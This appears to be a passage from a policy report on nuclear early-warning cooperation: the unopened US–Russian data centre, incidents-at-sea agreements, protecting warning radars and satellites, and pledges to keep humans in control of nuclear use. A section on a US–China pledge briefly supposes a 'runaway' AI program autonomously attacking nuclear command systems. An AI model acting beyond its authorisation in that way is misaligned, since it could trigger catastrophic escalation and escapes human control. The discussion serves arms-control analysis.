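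A report would contain much the same seven facts as in Colorado, with the launch time to the minute and the heading to the nearest degree. Neither side would reveal which sensor had detected the launch. In the first phase, the reports would cover the two countries' own long-range missiles and nearly all of their space launches. The second phase would add their shorter-range missiles, generally those that fly more than 1,500 kilometres. In the third phase, each side would also report other countries' missiles heading for either of them, and any foreign launch that might confuse the other side's warning system.

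John Steinbruner, an American security scholar, thought the reports were too crude for a crisis. He points out in *The Significance of Joint Missile Surveillance* that they would give no margins of error, so Russian officers could hardly compare them with their own readings. A report of "multiple" missiles could mean two or two hundred. For a missile that flew 8,000 kilometres, an officer who worked out the target from the rounded heading alone could be off by about 50 kilometres.

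A larger gap was that the memorandum gave the centre the job of resolving "ambiguous situations" but left the procedure to a joint commission that would normally meet twice a year. The two governments had therefore not yet agreed on what the crews should do about a suspected false alarm.

### Why it never opened

The best-documented reasons the project stalled are tax and liability. The memorandum postponed both questions and barred construction until the two sides had settled liability. Fox News reported in 2001 that, according to Pentagon official Philip Jamison, Russia wanted the United States to pay taxes on imported equipment and accept liability for the building work. American officials did not want to set a precedent for other projects.

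Jamison was still negotiating in 2008. A leaked cable, the State Department's *June 25, 2008 U.S.-Russia Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) Legal Experts Meeting* (2008), describes liability and taxes as an impediment since 2000. When the Russian lawyers asked what could go wrong, the Americans suggested a drunken visitor wrecking the computers or an accident in the car park. By the end of the day, the Russian delegation had provisionally accepted that the governments would not sue each other, but it would not exempt American contractors from Russian law, and the tax clauses still needed review. The Americans suggested meeting again in Moscow in early August, and Russia and Georgia went to war on 8 August.

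The view that missile defence and worsening relations doomed the centre is a reasonable inference. Steinbruner argued in 2001 that George W. Bush's arrival had in effect suspended the project, because the new administration was keener on missile defences and less inclined to work with Russia. He saw no sign that Bush and Putin had even tried to resolve the tax dispute when they met that June. By then the building was empty, and teenagers were reportedly drinking there.

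The two governments also agreed in 2006 on liability for disposing of weapons plutonium, which is far more hazardous than running the centre. But they were still sending lawyers to discuss the centre in 2008, and the head of the Russian delegation said it was important to have it working soon. Most likely, both governments wanted the centre but not enough to make concessions.

Later proposals focused on missiles from third countries. In 2007 Russia offered data from two radars that could watch Iran, but Washington rejected the radars as technically inadequate. Washington later proposed sharing near-real-time warnings at centres in Moscow or near Brussels. *Regional Ballistic Missile Defense in the Context of Strategic Stability* (2021), a joint study by the US National Academy of Sciences and the Russian Academy of Sciences, recommended reviving the Moscow centre under a new name and sharing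 processed rather than raw data. Its case rests mostly on defending against other countries' missiles, where neither government would suspect the other of being the attacker.

### What a second source is worth

In a 2001 paper for the Cato Institute, Geoffrey Forden counts four false alerts in about twenty years and finds that reliable satellites reassured leaders in three of them. Countries with gaps in their own satellite coverage therefore have the most to gain from shared data. Russia was in that position in 2000, when its satellites could not watch every route of attack continuously, and again in 2015, when it had only radar. China might be in that position today, though its satellite network is new and outsiders cannot easily judge its gaps. The United States needs the data least, but it would benefit if its rivals had fewer false alarms.

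How much a feed helps depends on who supplies it. In the hypothetical Taiwan crisis described earlier, Chinese officers put the chance of a real attack at 49 per cent after the first alarm. Suppose they can also see an American feed, which fails for technical reasons 1 per cent of the time. If the United States is the attacker, it doctors the feed to show no launch 90 per cent of the time and otherwise cuts it off. If a third country is the attacker, the United States leaves the feed unaltered, but the feed misses the launch 5 per cent of the time.

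| What the Chinese officers see | Chance of a real attack if they suspect the United States | Chance of a real attack if they suspect a third country |
|---|---|---|
| The feed shows no launch | 47% | 5% |
| The feed goes dead | 91% | 49% |

Officers who suspect an attack learn almost nothing from data showing no launches if the suspected attacker supplies it, but the same data from a country outside the conflict is nearly enough to rule out an attack. Forden reached a similar conclusion without calculating it. He expected Russian officers to disbelieve American data in a crisis and wanted Washington to help Russia repair its own satellites. But he thought joint centres could help China, India and Pakistan, with the United States and Russia supplying the data from outside the conflict. By the same logic, Chinese officers who fear an American attack would learn more from Russian data than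 from American data.

Doctoring the feed may be harder than assumed. The attacker would have to delete its own missiles from the data in real time, perhaps with the other side's officers in the room, while leaving in every launch the other side could check independently.

The dead feed is the more troubling case, because an ordinary technical fault would alarm the officers just as an unanswered hotline call would. Steinbruner similarly feared that a centre that worked well in peacetime but failed under the pressure of a confrontation would be "a potential catastrophe waiting to happen".

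Even a friendly country can stop sharing early-warning data. In October 2026 Ukraine went about a week without American warnings of Russian ballistic missiles, and several attacks on Kyiv came without notice. Volodymyr Zelenskyy then said that Washington had restored the warnings, according to *US restores ballistic missile warnings to Ukraine* (Murdoch, 2026).

### What the data would give away

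Shared reports also reveal the limits of the sensors behind them, even when the sender withholds the source. Under the Moscow plan, the United States would have sent Russia reports on Russian launches, and Russia would have done the same for American launches. Russian engineers knew when and where their own test missiles had taken off, so they could have measured how quickly and accurately the American system detected them. A missing report would have shown them what the system could not detect. The sender could hide these limits by delaying reports and rounding the numbers, but this would make the data less useful in an emergency.

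Machine learning makes sharing early-warning data riskier. With enough reports, a rival could train a model to imitate the other side's warning software, then search for flight paths or decoys that the model misclassifies. Seven rounded facts per launch would help little with this, but raw infrared recordings would help a lot. The memorandum of 2000 allowed each side to use the information only for the purposes of the agreement, but neither side could have checked whether the other was also using it to train a model.

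Another objection is that better data might make leaders too ready to act on them. In *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch*, Pavel Podvig argues that upgrading Russia's warning system would most likely increase the risk, by adding new parts to a complicated system and raising confidence in it. He would prefer to change the procedures that depend on the warning. His argument is weaker for a shared feed used mainly to contradict alarms, unless officers start to treat the feed as a second confirmation that an attack is under way.

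### An archive for testing

AI gives governments a reason to share old data even if they will not share live data. Pooled records of the odd events that cause false alarms would give developers of warning software more test cases. If a program sorts 3,000 difficult but harmless events without raising a false alarm, its developers can be about 95 per cent confident that its false-alarm rate on such events is below 1 in 1,000. In 1979 and 1980 American officers evaluated roughly 100 possible threats a year. At that rate, one country would need about thirty years to collect 3,000 events, while three countries with similar experience would need about ten.

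The Moscow format would not work for this purpose, because its reports would already contain the classification the software is supposed to make, such as "submarine-launched missile". A useful archive needs the original sensor data, the information militaries guard most closely. They might release recordings from retired satellites, but software that does well on data from a 1980s sensor may do badly on data from a current one.

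A less revealing alternative to sharing sensor data would be to share descriptions of false alarms. For the 1983 alarm, Russia could supply the time, the satellite's position, the angle of the sun and the height of the clouds. American and Chinese engineers could then simulate how the scene would look to their own sensors, without seeing any Russian data. Computer faults such as the 1980 chip failure would be harder to describe. A government might also withhold descriptions, more from fear of embarrassment than of espionage.

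Engineers should use a shared archive to test their programs, not to train them. If all three countries trained on the same data, their systems could develop the same blind spots, and one unusual event might alarm Washington, Moscow and Beijing at once. Any later exchange of live data would then also be less useful.

Governments could compromise between sharing live data and sharing none by releasing their warning records after a year. No government could then falsify the records to hide an attack in progress, and a broken link would not cause alarm. Officers could also see how often the other side's reports had been right, which would help them decide how far to trust a live message later. But the delay would do little to hide what the sensors can detect, because satellites stay in service for many years.

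### What each pair of countries has

Between the United States and Russia, nothing comparable has operated since the Colorado centre closed in January 2000. They still exchange launch notices.

China and Russia probably have the closest technical ties, since Russian specialists have helped build China's warning network. Russia has reportedly hoped to link the two systems, which would extend China's view over the North Pole and the Atlantic. Neither government has announced an exchange of live data.

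The United States and China have no arrangement for sharing early-warning data, nor even an agreement on launch notices. Small Wars Journal's *Missile Defense, The Future of Arms Control, and the Three-Body Problem* (2026) proposes data centres for all three countries, with each government filtering out sensitive details before sharing. The plan would start with Washington and Moscow, because Beijing sees Western calls for transparency as attempts to probe its capabilities. China also has a smaller arsenal, which gives it another reason to withhold data, since uncertainty about what its forces can do helps protect them. Sharing a list of harmless natural events would reduce that protection only a little, far less than a live feed would.

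## Rules for military encounters and protection of warning systems

Officers are more likely to believe a false warning if something alarming has just happened, such as a collision between warships or the sudden loss of a radar. Since 1972, rival armed forces have agreed on rules of conduct meant to make some of these events less common. The rules for ships and aircraft that meet at close range are detailed, and American and Russian crews have mostly followed them. Fewer rules protect satellites, radars and command networks, although interference with these would affect early warning far more directly.

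### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s American and Soviet crews followed each other's ships around the world, often at dangerous distances. Soviet warships collided with the American destroyer *Walker* in 1967. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its crew, after flying close to the carrier *Essex* several times. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo 2012) also describes mock attacks and deliberate bumping. The United States proposed talks in the spring of 1968, the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, and the two navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

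Under the agreement, warships must stay well clear of each other and must not disrupt the other side's formations. A ship on surveillance must keep far enough away not to endanger the ship it is following. Crews may not aim weapons at a passing ship or shine lights at its bridge. Pilots may not fly mock attacks or perform aerobatics over ships. Captains announce their manoeuvres with international flag and light signals, and with special signals that the two navies devised. Each government gives notice of dangerous activities at sea, normally three to five days ahead, according to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists. The two sides never settled whether to set a minimum distance, as the U.S. Naval Institute's *Revisit Incidents at Sea* recounts, so each captain has to judge what "well clear" means.

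No court or inspector enforces these rules, and breaking them carries no penalty. A navy that thinks the other has broken them complains through the naval attaché, and once a year officers from both sides review the past year's incidents together. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, describes how this worked in 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In April the US Navy complained of eight incidents in just over two weeks involving the *Harlan County*, a landing ship sent to observe a Soviet exercise. The navy's top admiral considered postponing the annual review, but a Pentagon lawyer objected that the review was the place to seek redress and that Moscow might call a postponement a breach. The Americans went to Moscow as planned but declined the lavish outings, and their hosts repeatedly pointed out that the Soviet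 Navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

### Whether the agreement reduced incidents

Pedrozo reports that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years. He takes the figures from an article by retired admiral Eric McVadon and does not explain what counted as an incident.

Relations also improved in the early 1970s, the United States withdrew from Vietnam, and new international collision rules came into force in 1977. Winkler's dissertation, *Cold War at sea*, describes several quiet years after 1972, followed by changes in American strategy that brought the two fleets into closer contact. If the fleets met less often in the quiet years, the rules explain only part of the fall in incidents. For example, if they met a third less often, the 60 per cent fall in incidents would be only a 40 per cent fall in incidents per meeting.

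The 1980s offer a better test, because relations were bad and the fleets met more often. By Winkler's account, crews still behaved correctly, with small exceptions. Some complaints also led to changes. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, Soviet crews harassed American ships until the US Navy protested under the agreement, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016). The American navy secretary, John Lehman, said in 1983 that patterns of Soviet harassment had ended after the Americans raised them at a review, and that American pilots had changed how they approached Soviet bombers after Soviet complaints. Lehman had an interest in praising his own navy, but he was also admitting that the Soviet complaints had been worth acting on.

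The agreement did not prevent deliberate collisions. In February 1988 two Soviet warships rammed two American warships that had entered Black Sea waters to challenge the Soviet claim to them. Yuan Zhang, a historian at Wuhan University, argues in *Beyond Competition* that the agreement did not ease the tension and "merely changed the form of confrontation". That is probably right, but the change was still worthwhile because it made confrontation safer.

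The reviews continued after the Cold War. In June 2016 the navies met in Naples after a year of close Russian passes, one of them an estimated 30 feet from an American destroyer, according to Stars and Stripes' *Navy chief* (2016). The latest review that either navy seems to have announced was in Moscow in May 2021 (U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021)). Russia still wants such agreements with other countries. In October 2026 its embassy in Copenhagen said that Denmark had refused to discuss one, despite three dangerous encounters in the Baltic since August 2025, according to the Russian newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta* (2026). In one of them, by the Russian account, a Danish helicopter came within ten metres of a Russian ship.

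### The 1989 clause on command networks

In June 1989 the heads of the American and Soviet armed forces, William Crowe and Mikhail Moiseyev, signed an agreement that covers electronic interference, which the Incidents at Sea Agreement does not. The text, published by the United Nations as *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (1990), deals with four activities: straying into the other side's territory, using lasers that could injure people or damage equipment, hampering the other side in a jointly declared "special caution area", and interfering with command and control networks. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pact on Accidental Clashes OKd*, American and Soviet officials said that the agreement covered only unintentional acts and was not meant to prevent incidents like the shooting down of the Korean airliner.

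The agreement defines interference as actions that "hamper, interrupt or limit" the signals and systems through which an armed force controls its people and equipment. A unit that detects interference and suspects nearby forces of the other side of causing it may tell them so by radio. An annex lists the frequencies and standard phrases. The receiving unit checks whether its own activities are the cause and, if so, must stop them quickly. It does not have to explain what it was doing. A joint commission reviews compliance every year.

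This procedure is sensible, but it gives early warning very little protection. It applies only in peacetime, and only when the two forces are close to each other and the interference could injure people or damage equipment. A hacker thousands of kilometres away is not "in proximity" to anyone's forces. The definition of equipment excludes spacecraft, and therefore warning satellites. The wording would also be hard to apply to false data in a radar feed, because the damage would come later, when someone acted on the data.

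Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It* suggests that Washington and Moscow could draw on this clause for rules on cyber incidents. The most useful part would be the duty to check for interference and stop it, which lets a government end the interference without admitting to an attack. AI would complicate the checking, because if software chooses a jammer's frequencies, the officer who receives the complaint may not know whether the jammer is responsible. The officer would need a log that somebody can read within minutes.

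### American and Chinese ships and aircraft

The United States and China have more arrangements for encounters at sea and in the air than for nuclear warnings, but the encounter arrangements have had less effect than the American–Soviet ones.

| Arrangement | Parties | What it provides | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | United States, Soviet Union | Binding rules for warships and military aircraft, with yearly reviews | No minimum distance |
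| Dangerous Military Activities agreement, 1989 | United States, Soviet Union | Procedures for stopping accidental harm, including interference with networks | Only in peacetime and at close range |
| Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, 1998 | United States, China | Regular talks on safety at sea and in the air | No rules of behaviour |
| Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, 2014 | 21 Pacific navies, including both | Standard signals, radio phrases and safety advice | Voluntary; leaves out coast guards and fishing boats |
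| Memorandum on encounters, 2014 | United States, China | Rules for warships and, since 2015, for military aircraft | Voluntary; leaves out civilian vessels |

Eurasia Review's *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement?* describes the 1998 agreement as little more than an agreement "to talk about talking". The agreement did not prevent the 2001 collision near Hainan, though the two militaries used it to discuss the collision afterwards. *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that incidents also continued after 2014. In October 2023 the Pentagon said that Chinese pilots had made more than 180 risky intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the whole previous decade. American officials reported a sharp fall after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met that November. The count comes from only one side, but the rules were the same before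 and after the fall, so instructions from Beijing seem to have mattered more than the rules.

The lack of binding rules probably explains little, since the 1972 agreement had no means of enforcement either. Pedrozo's main reason is more convincing. Both Cold War navies wanted freedom to sail anywhere, and each shadowed the other, so both gained from doing it safely. China objects to American surveillance within 200 nautical miles of its coast, which the United States considers legal. As with hotlines, making the flights safer is of limited use to China because it wants them to stop.

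Many of the vessels involved also fall outside rules between navies. In March 2009 two Chinese cargo ships, directed by government vessels, tried to snag the cable that the American surveillance ship *Impeccable* was towing, and then stopped in front of the ship. Pedrozo found that Chinese civilian agencies carried out most of the harassment between 2005 and 2009. (Another of Pedrozo's objections, that an agreement would flatter a weak Chinese navy, has aged badly.)

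The consultations have depended on politics. The Americans attended the 1980 review in Moscow despite the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but China suspended the maritime talks, along with other channels, in August 2022, and they did not resume until 2024. The latest annual session took place in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026. China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026) reports that officers reviewed how the two sides had carried out the 2014 memorandum and discussed topics for 2027, but it gives no figures for incidents.

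### Treaties that protected satellites

The SALT agreements of 1972 contain the earliest ban on interfering with a rival's sensors. The United States and the Soviet Union each promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means, the satellites and other remote sensors used to check compliance, and not to deliberately conceal weapons from them. Later treaties, including New START, included the same promise. It was easy to keep because each government needed its own satellites to watch the other.

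These bans protect sensors in their role as treaty monitors. A warning satellite that also records missile tests has a good claim to protection, but the treaties name no particular system. The protection also ends with the treaty, as New START's has. The similar clause in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 covers only the monitoring of underground nuclear tests. China never joined any of these treaties. The Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971 still requires its parties to report interference with warning systems, but it does not forbid the interference.

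### Drones against Russian radars, 2024

In May 2024 Ukrainian drones hit the Voronezh early-warning station near Armavir in southern Russia, and satellite images showed damage to one of its radar buildings. A few days later another drone targeted the Voronezh station near Orsk, more than 1,500 kilometres from Ukraine, with little visible effect.

The *Washington Post* reported that American officials had raised concerns with Kyiv because Russia might think someone was undermining its nuclear deterrent. A Ukrainian official told the paper that Russia used the radars to monitor Ukrainian drones and missiles. This is doubtful for drones, which fly below a distant radar's horizon, but more plausible for ballistic missiles fired at Crimea, which could climb into view of the Armavir radar. The Orsk radar faces the wrong way to be much use in the war.

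Russia's published principles already listed attacks on critical military sites as a possible reason for nuclear use if they would disrupt a nuclear response, and the November 2024 revision kept this condition. Moscow talked of an asymmetric response but took no nuclear step that it publicly tied to the strikes. It still had its satellites and the northern radars that cover the Arctic routes, and it had little reason to expect an imminent American attack. Either of these conditions might not hold in a confrontation with NATO, so Russia's restraint in 2024 is weak evidence of how it would act then.

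Ukraine broke no agreement, and a military radar is ordinarily a lawful target in war. A pledge among the nuclear powers would not have bound Kyiv. At most, it could have committed Washington to press Kyiv earlier or to withhold help with such strikes. In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) expect the problem to grow because AI-enabled conventional weapons give states without nuclear arms new ways to attack nuclear command systems.

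### When spying looks like an attack

AI can now find flaws in software and break into defended networks quickly, cheaply and with little human help. A warning centre is therefore more likely to find an intruder in its systems, and its staff will have less time to work out what the intruder wants.

Staff who find an intruder in a warning system's network may be unable to tell whether the intruder is spying or preparing an attack. Copying a radar's maintenance records requires much the same access as switching the radar off. Even if the staff find no destructive code, the intruder could install it later. The political scientist Ben Buchanan described this problem for computer networks in general in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2016). States break into each other's networks partly for defence, but the victims have to plan for the worst. In a nuclear crisis, that means planning for the possibility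 that a rival is about to blind the warning system and strike.

Many warning systems also have conventional uses. The American satellites that would detect a nuclear attack also detect the ballistic missiles that Russia fires at Kyiv. In a war over Taiwan, China would have a strong conventional reason to jam or hack these satellites, because they would help defend American ships and bases. James Acton argued in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018) that Washington could mistake such an attack for preparation for nuclear war. The Pentagon's 2018 review of nuclear policy listed attacks on "warning and attack assessment capabilities" among those that might justify a nuclear response.

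### A pledge to leave nuclear command networks alone

In September 2026 Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published proposals from a long-running dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University, summarised in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Sisson proposes that the United States and China give only humans the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on each other's nuclear command systems, because a country attacked by a runaway program could easily think the attack was deliberate. Jiang proposes a red line against AI attacking these systems autonomously, and a shared definition of human control so that both governments use the term for the same practices. Neither government has endorsed the proposals.

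Both rules would leave important gaps, since a human could still order an attack and spying would stay legal. Their main value would be to give each government a reason to keep autonomous hacking tools away from the most dangerous targets, which it should want to do anyway. They would also make it more believable that an intrusion by a runaway program was an accident, if the program's owner reported it quickly.

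A pledge not to intrude at all would go further, but it would require states to give up more. Intelligence agencies want to know what a rival's nuclear forces are doing, and military planners may want the option of disrupting a launch. China also keeps nuclear and conventional missiles in the same branch of its armed forces, so American planners would worry that the pledge protected conventional units too. CNAS doubted in 2021 that the major powers had clear shared interests in how they behave in cyberspace, and the 2013 cyber arrangement does not suggest otherwise.

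The pledge would also make intrusions rarer but give officers more reason to fear each one. Suppose that over some years a rival enters another country's warning networks 20 times to spy and once to prepare an attack. Each intrusion then has about a 5 per cent chance of being preparation for an attack. If a pledge stops 18 of the spying operations but not the one preparing an attack, three intrusions remain, and the chance rises to 33 per cent. Spies who broke the pledge would therefore do more harm than spies do now, and a partial pledge that agencies quietly ignored could be worse than none.

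A narrower promise looks more practical. Governments would agree not to physically attack, jam or disruptively hack fixed warning radars and dedicated warning satellites. India and Pakistan signed a comparable agreement in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and have exchanged lists of the sites every January since 1992. Warning radars suit such a list because they are huge and every rival already knows where they are, but a list of computer networks would help hackers. The promise would be hardest to keep for satellites that also have conventional uses, because a government losing a conventional war would be tempted to blind them.

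### Uncrewed vehicles near nuclear forces

Drones at sea and in the air will also encounter nuclear forces, some of them while out of contact with a human operator. CNAS suggests an "international autonomous incidents agreement" modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. CNAS's best argument is that other states can see how a drone behaves even though they cannot see its code.

The 1972 text would need changes first. It relies on a captain to judge what "well clear" means and to answer signals. Programmers need a specific distance, which the negotiators left open, so the governments would have to agree on one. They would also have to decide who answers when a warship signals to a vessel with nobody aboard. In December 2016 a Chinese crew seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea while the American ship that had launched it was nearby, and China returned it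 five days later. Seizing a manned submarine would very likely have caused a far more serious crisis.

CNAS also proposes marking vehicles to show how autonomous they are, but concedes that states might lie and that observers might misread an accurate mark. States could also promise that their autonomous vehicles will fire only if fired upon. This would help only if the software can recognise an attack reliably, since a vehicle that mistook a flare or a collision for an attack would fire first. States might also abandon the rules in war, as they did when submarines could not follow the old law on seizing ships without exposing themselves to attack.

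Closing areas to autonomous vehicles seems the most workable idea near nuclear forces. Governments could keep the vehicles away from coastal warning radars and the approaches to submarine bases, whose locations are public. CNAS expects such zones to be hardest to agree on where territory is disputed, which rules out much of the South China Sea. A zone also could not protect a missile submarine on patrol, because declaring the zone would show a rival where to look.

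## Promises to keep humans in control

Since 2022, several governments have promised that people, not machines, will control the use of nuclear weapons. Hardly anyone disputes this principle, but governments differ on how many of the steps before the launch order it covers. A promise that covers only the order does not restrict AI in early warning.

### How the wording narrowed

In July 2022, ahead of a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France jointly promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review repeated the commitment that October. SIPRI (2026), a peace research institute in Stockholm, summarises the US commitment as keeping a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing or carrying out a decision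 to start or stop using nuclear weapons. These are the broadest promises any nuclear power has made, because they also cover informing the decision, which is the purpose of an early-warning system.

Washington then tried to persuade other governments to adopt the same wording. It put a similar sentence into the first version of its Political Declaration on military AI, in February 2023, but dropped it from the final version that November. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, urged China and Russia to make the same commitment as the three Western governments. At a summit in Seoul that September, about 60 states, including the United States, endorsed a document that again covered actions "informing" nuclear decisions. China attended but did not endorse it.

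Two months later, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes the sentence from the American account of the meeting. The sentence left out the earlier reference to informing the decision. Neither government has explained the omission, but China was building its warning network at the time and had an obvious reason not to limit the software in it.

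American law is narrower than American policy. In Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress declared that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". That principle concerns what happens after the president has decided, and Congress attached no penalty to the provision, although AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) describes it as a call for a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. A stricter bill from 2023, which never became law, would have barred federal money for any nuclear launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control. Guerra (2025) still wants Congress to write a human-in-the-loop requirement into federal law.

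### Where the three governments stand now

Chinese officials usually talk about human control of weapons in general. In March 2026 Jiang Bin, a defence ministry spokesperson, said that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). Jiang was answering a question about reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that Li Chijiang of the Foreign Ministry said the same at an international summit on military AI, where both China and the United States declined to join the closing declaration.

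The formula does not specify whether a radar or a data-fusion program counts as a "relevant weapon system". According to the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, China's arms-control white paper of November 2025 presents improvements in strategic early warning and in command and control as a response to American nuclear policy. The paper does not suggest that Beijing wants to slow the modernisation of its warning system.

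China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), the Chinese account of the September 2026 summit in Washington, attributes the sentence "AI must be kept under human control" to Xi alone. The passage is about AI in general and does not mention nuclear weapons. Lonergan writes that the sentence echoes the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons. However, the joint list of results, in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), includes the AI dialogue and the incident channel but no promise on human control. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs.

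The Trump administration has not withdrawn the promises of 2022 and 2024 but has done little with them. The Irregular Warfare Center, a Pentagon research body, notes that the Political Declaration also remains in place but seems to receive little attention. STRATCOM's commander repeated the human-in-the-loop promise to the Senate in 2025. His successor said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). The nearest thing to a renewal came in November, when Bessent reported that Trump and Xi wanted humans involved in military decisions, but he gave no wording and did not mention nuclear weapons specifically.

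Russia has made no formal pledge about AI. Its published principles on nuclear deterrence reserve the decision on nuclear use for the president but do not restrict software in the warning chain. Even Perimeter keeps a human crew, so Moscow could probably sign a promise worded like the one in Lima without changing anything.

### The United Nations vote and the Rome Declaration

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of integrating AI into the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons. It urged nuclear-armed states to keep human control over such systems and to publish policies that say so. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against, and China abstained. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France had promised much of what the resolution asked for, but they were unwilling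 to let states without nuclear weapons set the terms.

More than 200 Nobel laureates, scientists, religious leaders and other participants gathered for the assembly that adopted the Rome Declaration of 16 July 2026. No government backs the declaration. According to the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), it calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems. It also calls for longer decision times and for fail-safe reviews, in which a government checks whether any person or AI could take control of its nuclear forces or manipulate them. Negotiators could disagree widely about what counts as "reckless".

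### Which steps each promise covers

The process from detection to launch has six steps. A program detects a possible launch, merges data from several sensors, assesses whether an attack is under way and recommends responses. A leader then gives an order, and crews launch the missiles. In the table, "unclear" means that a government could plausibly read the wording either way.

| Promise or appeal | Detection | Fusion | Assessment | Recommendation | Order | Launch |
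|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–UK–French statement and US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Biden–Xi agreement, 2024 | No | No | No | No | Yes | Unclear |
| US defence act, Section 1638 | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| China's formula on "relevant weapon systems" | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
| UN resolution, 2025 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
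| Rome Declaration, 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Yes |

The scope of the promise in the first row depends on the meaning of "critical". If a human must take part in every action critical to informing the president, a program should not be able to declare an attack by itself. But a program that discards a faint radar track as clutter before any person sees it may also have taken a critical action. The Pentagon has not said which actions it considers critical.

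The UN resolution covers nuclear command, control and communications, which governments define differently. Su and colleagues report that the American definition includes the infrastructure for situational awareness, which would cover warning satellites and radars. In China the term refers mainly to the software and applications of command-and-control systems. The resolution could therefore apply to American warning software but not to Chinese warning software. Su and colleagues also found that states have yet to define which actions must stay under human oversight.

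According to RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, the Biden–Xi agreement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but both governments have been exploring AI in the systems that support that decision. RSIS thinks it is unrealistic to expect them to limit that work given their current relations.

Suppose a false report of an attack reaches a leader who has eight minutes to respond, and the satellite and radar results disagree. If staff can show the two results separately, the leader might reject the report 99 times in 100. If a program has merged them into one score of 94 per cent, the leader might reject it only 90 times in 100. In both cases a human makes the decision, so the government has kept its promise, but with these invented numbers a mistaken launch is ten times as likely in the second case. Automation bias would widen the gap.

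### The detargeting promises of 1994 and 1998

Nuclear powers have made similar promises before. On 14 January 1994 in Moscow, Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin announced that by 30 May they would stop aiming strategic missiles at each other's countries. Russia and China made each other a promise of the same kind that September. On 27 June 1998 in Beijing, Clinton and Jiang Zemin agreed not to target their strategic nuclear weapons at each other. China had wanted a mutual promise not to use nuclear weapons first, but the United States refused.

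For the United States, detargeting meant changing data in the missiles' guidance systems. Some missiles could sit in their silos with no target loaded. The older Minuteman III needed one, so the US Air Force gave it a point in the open ocean. Planners kept the wartime targets on file. Bruce Blair, a former American launch officer who became a leading critic of high alert levels, estimated that American crews could restore them within seconds and Russian crews in about ten seconds. Neither country could check the other's settings, because a missile in a silo looks the same whatever its computer holds.

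The one practical benefit of the promises was that a Minuteman launched by accident would probably have landed in the sea. Blair doubted that this was true of Russian missiles, because by his account one launched without authority would revert to its wartime target. China at the time kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles, so an accidental Chinese nuclear launch was already very unlikely.

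Detargeting did nothing about mistaken warnings, since a leader who believes that an attack is under way will order crews to restore the targets. The Norwegian rocket alarmed Russia in January 1995, less than eight months after detargeting took effect. The promise also lost value as a political signal. Clinton often told American audiences that no Russian missiles were pointed at their children. This was true in a sense, but Russia could have restored the targets in ten seconds. On 3 January 2022 the five recognised nuclear powers reaffirmed that none of their weapons were targeted at one another or any other state. Eight weeks later, three days after invading Ukraine, Vladimir Putin put Russia's deterrent forces on a "special mode of combat duty".

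Like detargeting, a promise of human control is easy to make, and other countries cannot see whether it is kept. It may be harder to reverse, because no government is known to have built a system that launches without people, and building one in a crisis would take far longer than the ten seconds needed to reverse detargeting. But this protection weakens as governments automate the earlier steps. Once software detects a possible attack, merges the sensor data, assesses the threat and recommends a response, removing the person at the end could take little more than a change of settings.

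### Whether the pledges are worth having

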